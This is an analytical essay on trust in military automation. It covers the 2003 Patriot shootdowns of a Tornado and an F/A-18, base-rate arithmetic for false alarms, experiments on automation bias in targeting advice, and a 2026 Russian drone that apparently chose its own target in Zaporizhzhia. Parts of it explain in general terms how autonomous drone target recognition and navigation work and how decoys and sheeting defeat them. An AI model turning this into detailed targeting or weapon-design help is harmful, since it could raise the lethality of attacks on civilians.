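At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles picked up the jet on radar. Its descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed one heading straight for the battery. The crew challenged it and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) sets out the British inquiry's findings.

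The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The identification check failed on both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The transponder had passed a check before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission.

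The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) concludes that this left Mode 4 as the crew's only means of recognising friendly aircraft. A radio call would have taken too long once the alarm appeared, but headquarters could have used the relay beforehand to tell the crew to narrow the criteria, which they could have done by hand.

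According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

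US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder. The British explanation, which includes failures on both sides, is more convincing because a dead transponder explains why the Patriot crew couldn't confirm that the jet was friendly, but not why the computer classified it as a missile. Both inquiries agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the British board criticised those rules as too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

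### The F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, attributed the attack to a belief that the battery was an enemy one. The battery didn't fire, so the pilot's mistake caused the damage.

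StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a less authoritative source, adds that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the controls to correct a wrong classification or stop a launch.

Allied pilots already had reason to fear Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that some had to release decoy chaff, manoeuvre violently and call radar planes for help when a Patriot locked on to them. Their distrust was reasonable after the Tornado's loss, but it was also dangerous, because a pilot who expects a radar lock to lead to a launch has little time to find out whose radar it is.

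### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computer could remain in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre labelled the track as one. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile, apparently heading for that battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

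The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a launch, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired two missiles, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

The Washington Post reported that the centre had ordered the battery to fire. But the investigation summary quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC story) refers to an order to bring the battery to "launch status", which fits Hawley's account better. According to the summary, soldiers had also broken the procedures for reaching that status.

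There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The second battery's report was weak confirmation of the first because the two radars may have created the ghost track together. The lack of an IFF response was also little help, since a crew would expect none from a real missile. Hawley thinks the interceptor used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the nearby F/A-18. Scharre considers this possible but says the reason is still unknown.

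The standby rule failed partly because the officer used "ready" to mean preparation, while the computer treated it as permission to fire. The rule also gave the crews no new information. Checking the display again would have shown them the same false track, and more time helps only if someone can use it to check the track against an independent source.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

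### What worked and what didn't

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the ballistic missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) reports a more sceptical assessment by the defence analyst Victoria Samson, who pointed out that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and that Patriot couldn't cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The board conceded that the ballistic missiles were slow, but noted that their short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude made them fairly demanding targets.

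Trust in the interceptors' technical performance was therefore largely justified in 2003, at least against the ballistic missiles they faced. Trust in the system's choice of targets was not, because two of the eleven engagements (18 per cent) killed friendly aircrew. The two kinds of trust overlap somewhat, since the problems with the Tornado's transponder and the ghost track were technical failures too. The board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Yet the Tornado engagement could have counted as a success in a test that measured only hits.

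### Why an accurate alarm can be wrong half the time

A small error rate can produce many false alarms if there are far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Suppose that 10 hostile missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft cross a battery's radar coverage. The computer flags 99 per cent of the missiles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the aircraft. Then:

- correct alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
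- chance that an alarm is a missile: 9.9 / (9.9 + 10) ≈ 0.50

An operator who is told that the computer is 99 per cent accurate might fire at every alarm, even though half of the alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The table assumes the same accuracy but varies the air traffic, or adds an IFF check that clears 95 per cent of the friendly aircraft flagged by the computer.

| Situation | Missiles flagged | Friendly aircraft flagged | Friendly share of alarms |
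|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, 1,000 aircraft | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| The same, with the IFF check | 9.9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100 missiles, 10 aircraft | 99 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 9 missiles, 41,000 aircraft | 8.9 | 410 | 98% |

The last row uses the real numbers from Iraq, where the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Patriot and its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. The computer in the example would have shot down 410, about 200 times as many. Even so, nearly a fifth of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft. Showing in advance that the error rate was as low as one in 20,000 would have taken about 60,000 test encounters without a mistake.

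The IFF check is effective in the example because it fails independently of the computer's classification. It provided no protection on 23 March because the Tornado's transponder was not transmitting. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would have helped by reducing the number of aircraft that the computer flagged.

### The case for automatic fire

Hawley, despite his criticisms, thinks some situations clearly require near-autonomous operation. A ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step, and a large salvo could overwhelm operators trying to check every track. Too little trust in the system can also be deadly, since a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may die. Missing even one ballistic missile can have severe consequences, as when a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in 1991.

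The arithmetic supports this view when there are many missiles and few friendly aircraft, as in the table's third row. Safeguard was built for roughly that situation. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, Patriot batteries engaged ballistic missiles only nine times in 30 days, while many coalition jets were flying.

Patriot may have saved more lives than it took, since any of the nine missiles could have hit a crowded camp. But this doesn't show that the protection required the three deaths. Loading the Mode 1 codes and using criteria suited to Iraq's weapons might have saved the Tornado without slowing Patriot's response to ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because the track looked like a ballistic missile and the crews believed they had to act quickly. Even there, a clear distinction between preparing to fire and firing would have given someone another chance to stop the launch.

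After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much damage the restriction would have allowed.

### Hawley's findings on the crews

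In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, who led the resulting study, wasn't surprised by the shootdowns. He had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

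Hawley's main finding was that the Army had treated automation as a reason to require less skill from crews. After 1991 it used less experienced crews and trained them less, mostly in rote drills. Supervising an automated system can take more expertise than operating a manual one, because the operator has to understand how the software works, notice a rare error and step in within seconds. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control. If so, the semi-automatic mode protected the Tornado less than it appeared to.

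Scharre describes both shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly. *Machine Failing* disputes this, at least for the Tornado. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a development process that gathered most operator feedback too late to change the design. It also argues that more experienced crews would probably have made little difference, because the crews had so little time and information. That seems right for the ghost track but less so for the Tornado, given the British finding that a short delay would probably have saved it.

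### Patriot after 2003

The Army changed the software and displays, added oversight of decisions to fire, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. The British Ministry of Defence adopted recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. These changes gave crews and pilots better reason for trust than further successful interceptions would have.

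Hawley was still unconvinced in 2017. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire. Much of the restored trust therefore came from restrictions on Patriot, and there was less evidence that the system had become good at distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy targets.

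Patriot batteries were in action again after the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Baird Maritime's *Top US general outlines initial timeline of US military operation in Iran*. Their use shows that commanders were willing to rely on Patriot, though they had few other ways to stop a ballistic missile. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury revealed about air and missile defense*, a commentary on the campaign, argues that coalition members still couldn't share radar pictures quickly enough. Batteries sometimes fired at the same threat, and friendly aircraft remained at risk. In 2005, the Defense Science Board had similarly warned that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

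On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian drone attack, in the worst known friendly-fire loss of aircraft in the war's early days. Patriot was not involved. Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot mistook the jets for enemies and fired three missiles. All six crew members ejected safely. Putting a person in charge of identification doesn't remove the base-rate problem, and a pilot expecting an attack can make the same mistake as a Patriot crew.

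## Experiments on how people respond to machine advice about targets

Experiments can test how people respond to different machine advice, which the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns couldn't do. Researchers ask people to identify a target, then show them a machine's advice and record whether they change their minds. In all the experiments below except one survey of officers, a person makes the final decision, so they concern decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons.

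### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 135 students to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, a student spent about five seconds viewing eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its own answer, the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Nobody told the students which answers were right.

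The robot disagreed with each student in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. It had told the students that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

Students reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. In a second experiment, 423 American adults online did so in 67 per cent of cases. Decisions to fire or hold fire changed about as often. The students' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of their second answers were right after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

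The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it, and people still gave way in 65 per cent of disagreements when the machine's advice appeared only in a text box. People's uncertainty mattered more. Students who gave way had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who stood firm. People who thought the robot intelligent also gave way more often.

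Holbrook and colleagues rightly call this overtrust, because the advice was random, but the participants had little chance of finding that out. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will disagree with an independent adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time in about four rounds out of 12, and in six or more rounds about one time in five. Six disagreements were therefore weak evidence that the robot was useless. The experiment shows that people will trust a machine's choice of targets without evidence, but not that they would ignore good evidence against it.

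### What bad advice costs

Suppose that an analyst identifies targets correctly 70 per cent of the time, gets random yes-or-no advice, and switches in two thirds of disagreements. Over 100 targets:

- The advice agrees with the analyst on 50 targets. The analyst changes nothing and is right on 35.
- The advice disagrees on the other 50, where the analyst was also right on 35. Switching spoils about 23 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, which leaves about 22 right.

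The analyst's accuracy falls from 70 to about 57 per cent. On the disagreements alone it is 43 per cent, close to the result for Holbrook's online participants.

More generally, let a be the analyst's accuracy, q the adviser's accuracy and s the share of disagreements in which the analyst switches. If their errors are independent, and the analyst is as likely to switch when right as when wrong, then:

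final accuracy = a + s(q − a)

| Adviser's accuracy | Never switches | Switches in a third of disagreements | Switches in two thirds | Always switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 77% | 83% | 90% |

Switching at the same rate lowers accuracy by 13 points when the adviser is random but raises it by 13 when the adviser is very good, so a high rate of switching is not an error in itself. An analyst who never follows an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time is 20 points less accurate than one who always does. The formula slightly overstates the harm if people switch more readily when their first judgement is wrong, as Holbrook's participants did.

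### Experience with AI in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested or still being tested, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

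Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted about half of all answers, so participants switched in at most about 46 per cent of the rounds where it disagreed with them, somewhat less often than Holbrook's participants. They had first done five practice rounds with feedback, which showed them how good they were at the task. Those who got every practice round right later switched after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

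Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index of experience. Their main finding is that the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, novices avoid the machine, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts use it about as much as they should.

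The curve supports only part of that account, because it includes every switch, even those that corrected a mistake. There is better evidence from participants who had done badly in practice, among whom the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. The expert end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

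### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the aircraft task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all cases counted, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the cases where the advice was wrong, and after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

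The cadets also paid more attention to evidence. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still being tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the comparison group from the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this, but they can't prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, before AI chatbots became widespread, and the cadets were volunteers who were better at the task from the start. After the analysis accounted for the other differences, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so lessons about AI are a less likely explanation than something else about the cadets.

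Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, which they treat as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, which should have produced about half as many cadet cases as the 516 they report. That total is close to the number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If it includes rounds in which the AI agreed, cadets who were right and kept their answer were counted as averse.

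Aversion to machine advice can kill people. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

### What makes officers trust an AI weapon

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated nine profiles of the technology, with nine features varied at random, from its precision to the number of civilians it killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, can estimate how much each feature changes trust when the others vary too.

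The table groups the main results and the officers' written reasons by the three forms of trust. The effects are changes on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

| Form of trust | Feature | Effect | Officers' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | High rather than medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | It has to help the overall mission |
| Technical | Which other countries use it | None found | China may have developed counters |
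| Target | Maximum rather than moderate precision | +0.11 | Fewer false positives |
| Legal-ethical | Most rather than fewest civilian deaths | −0.31 | Civilian deaths should not far exceed soldiers saved |
| Legal-ethical | Full autonomy rather than control shared with a person | −0.09 | A person should be accountable and have the last word |
| Legal-ethical | International regulation rather than none | +0.09 | Outside oversight helps ensure compliance with international law |

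Some features fit more than one row. Full autonomy also removes a person who might catch a wrong target. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Civilian deaths may result from poor targeting or from a disproportionate attack.

Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that a technology will perform reliably, and explicitly leaves out rightful conduct. But the officers' concern about civilian deaths and regulation suggests that they included legal-ethical trust when asked simply whether they trusted a weapon. The sizes of the effects of civilian deaths and precision are harder to compare. In the survey, deaths ranged from almost none to very many, while precision ranged only from moderate to maximum, so officers had much more reason to react to deaths.

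Officers trusted fully autonomous technologies less than those that shared control with a person (an average of 0.59 against 0.68), but 0.59 is still above the middle of the scale, so they did not distrust them outright. They also trusted manually operated technologies less than those with shared control. The profiles described platforms and missions such as strikes, so the results are better evidence about weapons than about advice to leaders, although Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decision-making.

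### Advice about whose lives to save

Machine advice can also affect moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a dilemma with five options. Sacrificing every soldier to save every civilian would mean six million deaths, and sacrificing every civilian to save every soldier would mean four million.

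The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half of the cadets changed their answer (20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human). The assistant then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they started, and only one ended up less protective.

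Some cadets said they did not trust a computer's morals, but as a group they changed their answers about as much after the robot's advice as after the human's. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. Still, the quick reversals suggest that the advice changed which consideration cadets had in mind more than it changed their values. If so, a system that always presents the same number first, such as total deaths, could affect its users' decisions even if they don't regard it as a moral authority.

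### What raises and lowers trust

People rely heavily on first impressions when they have no other information. Mayer describes a model that distinguishes between the trust people bring to a machine, the trust they form in a particular situation, and the trust they learn through use. Holbrook's participants had almost no opportunity to develop trust through use. Their one practice round may also have made the robot seem competent, because the researchers had programmed it to agree with whatever the participant chose.

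Soldiers may start out less trusting. Mayer cites an Australian study that found service members deeply sceptical of autonomous weapons. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* notes that studies of Australian and Korean soldiers have been more descriptive than experimental, so they can't show what causes such attitudes.

Mayer found that visible errors reduce trust, sometimes too much, but such errors also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A machine's manner can offset the effect of an error on trust. Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put more trust in a robot that made an obvious mistake and reacted with humanlike emotion than in a neutral robot that made no mistakes. The emotional reaction is a poor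 basis for trust because it did not make the robot more accurate.

People defer more when a task is harder and time is shorter. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, switching rose by three or four percentage points, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so either could be responsible. Workload matters because a busy operator has less attention for monitoring the machine. Mayer also expects that people who have to act quickly won't stop to check the system's confidence level for its answer. Patriot crews with a minute to decide faced this time pressure.

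Training can help people judge advice, but it can also teach them a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), which did not involve military tasks, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also applied the bias to ambiguous cases. Practice with a targeting aid is therefore useful only if trainees find out when the aid was wrong. Mayer cites a warning by Roff and Danks that trust learned in basic training may not suit a realistic battlefield exercise, let alone a battle.

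### Do explanations help?

An explanation improves calibration if it leads people to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. In an invented example, an explanation raises the share of correct advice that people follow from 70 to 85 per cent, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 40 to 55 per cent. They may feel better informed, but they have become more compliant without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

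The evidence that explanations do better than this is fairly weak. Mayer reports that soldiers understood a small ground robot better when it displayed its intentions and reasoning, but understanding a robot better doesn't necessarily mean catching its errors. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It also found that designs work best when they make people question the advice and check it independently.

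Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer before seeing the advice, with no time limit, and still gave way in most disagreements. They couldn't look at the symbol again. Time to think is much more useful when people have something to check, such as a second sensor or the features of an aircraft's wing.

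### From experiments to combat

None of these experiments can predict how often soldiers in combat would follow a wrong recommendation. Holbrook's students and online participants had no military training, no commander and no second source of information, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Combat could make people defer more, because they are tired and rushed, or less, because they have trained for the job and will have to answer for the result. The findings about what influences people are more likely to apply to combat than the rates at which participants followed wrong advice. Uncertain people deferred to the machine more in both of Holbrook's experiments, as did people who were bad at the aircraft task in the nine-country survey.

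The West Point cadets are a closer match, but they were students answering a 12-minute survey. The war college officers had real experience but rated imaginary weapons, and Lushenko acknowledges that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. Officers' stated trust also may not predict what they would authorise. An earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), reports that officers can approve technologies they don't trust.

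The advice in the drone and aircraft experiments also came from a script, not a working AI. A real targeting aid might be right 95 per cent of the time, and users would then be right to defer to it far more than to Holbrook's robot. They would also see fewer mistakes, and research on consistently accurate machines suggests they would be worse at catching the ones that occurred.

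## The Russian drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front, after apparently choosing its target with nobody in contact with it. If Ukrainian investigators are right, it was an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition, whereas in the experiments on machine advice a person could still reject the machine's recommendation.

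### The attack and the evidence

UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) reports that Russian drones had been attacking the city's petrol stations since the morning. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes how another drone descended towards a petrol station that evening, failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), published the same day, reports that nine people were injured, including an eight-year-old boy, but says the drone hit the grounds of the station itself.

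In August The New York Times published an investigation based on evidence from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that normally needs a pilot and a radio link. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for receiving commands. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orins, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The memory was not encrypted, so investigators could view stored images of the terrain and read code that, they said, showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

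The code is the most important evidence on whether the drone chose its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna wouldn't prove much by itself, because a drone can also fly a programmed route without one. Radio silence wouldn't prove much for the same reason, and a drone might carry a Jetson only to navigate. Even the code only shows what the software could do, because the drone hit a wall before it reached anything on this flight. Investigators think it was heading for the station's propane tanks, but they infer this from its training and from where its operators sent it.

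The forensic evidence also comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that hadn't exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made the computers. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she made this conditional on the findings holding up.

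They fit what Ukraine had already found. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, had reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Until then, he had seen this design only in another Russian drone, the V2U. But Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* identifies the computer in a recovered Molniya as a different board, the FlyCore FC-202. Russia may have been trying several versions.

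### How such a drone finds a target

Before launching a V2U drone, operators load a route and pictures of the ground along it. Jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable over much of Ukraine, so the drone works out where it is by comparing its camera's view with the stored pictures, as IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us also seem to coordinate using visual markings, so a group may not need radio to stay together.

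After the drone passes its last programmed waypoint, its software searches for targets using a recogniser, a program trained on thousands of images of categories such as "military truck" or "fuel storage tank". A typical recogniser scores how closely each object in the camera's view resembles each category. If the score for a listed category passes a threshold, the software treats the object as a target and steers the drone into it.

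The target profile therefore consists of the list of categories, the threshold, and in practice the area where the drone searches. In Zaporizhzhia the drone searched around one petrol station, but the area can be much larger. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov gives the example of telling a drone to fly in a certain direction and look for the first warehouse.

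### Drones that lock on to a target a person has picked

Most drones that news reports call AI drones do less than this. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and marks it, and the software stores its image and follows it even if the radio link fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* stressed in June 2025 that such drones couldn't distinguish targets on their own. Ukraine's Bumblebee works this way, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes a Ukrainian interceptor that works this way too. It automates 95 per cent of the work of shooting down Russia's long-range Shahed drones, but only after an operator selects one. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes drones like these.

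Another way to defeat jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by a glass fibre. Russia is testing a Molniya that does this, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). It gives off no radio signal, but a person still flies it.

| Type of drone | Who picks the object | What jamming does | Can a person call off the attack late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Molniya | The pilot | Cuts the link | Yes, while the link lasts |
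| Lock-on drone | The pilot | Little, once the drone has locked on | Only if the link survives |
| Fibre-optic Molniya | The pilot | Nothing | Yes, unless the fibre breaks |
| AI Molniya | Software, in an area people set | Nothing | No |

Lock-on drones are moving closer to the bottom row. The distance at which their software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in the best conditions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. A lot can change on a street in that time, and if the link has failed, the pilot can't respond.

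### What failed on 6 July

The technical failure is the clearest. The drone found its way to the right petrol station but couldn't get past the building next to it. This may be because a drone can work out where it is from pictures of the ground, but not how tall a building is.

This attack doesn't show whether the recogniser also failed. It may have identified the propane tanks correctly and then steered the drone straight at them with a wall in between. Someone who wants to blow up propane tanks, even next to people's homes, would be right to place target trust in a recogniser that reliably finds them. A Ukrainian drone expert interviewed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) suspects that Russian drones hit civilians because their makers trained them to hit anything that moves, in which case those hits aren't recognition errors.

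The legal problem lies mostly in the planning of the attack rather than in the software. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. The shape of a propane tank doesn't show whether a station meets that test, or how many people would die if the tank exploded beside an apartment building. Only people could have settled these questions, and they had to do so before launch. They had time, because petrol stations don't move, and whoever programmed the flight could have seen from any map that people lived next door.

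Letting the drone choose its aim point therefore removed only a pilot's last chance to see the people and turn away. A Russian pilot would probably not have turned away. Russian forces attacked several of the city's petrol stations that day, and Gwara Media reports that they had used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, so the strike looks more like policy than a malfunction. Better target recognition would have helped the drone hit the station more accurately, and might have caused a larger explosion.

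### Nets, plastic sheeting and decoys

Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has since put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, along with plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks. The netting can stop any drone that flies into it. The sheeting is meant to break up a tank's outline so that a recogniser's score for it falls below the threshold. A recogniser trained on pictures of uncovered tanks might miss a covered one, though a pilot would probably still guess what was behind the plastic from the pumps, the canopy and the queue of cars.

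Decoys have the opposite effect, causing the recogniser to give a worthless object a high score. LB.ua's expert considers them useful but not a complete solution, since a human pilot who sees one real vehicle among nine dummies has the same problem, and developers can retrain a recogniser quickly. CSIS likewise finds that AI software can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but only if developers keep supplying it with new battlefield data.

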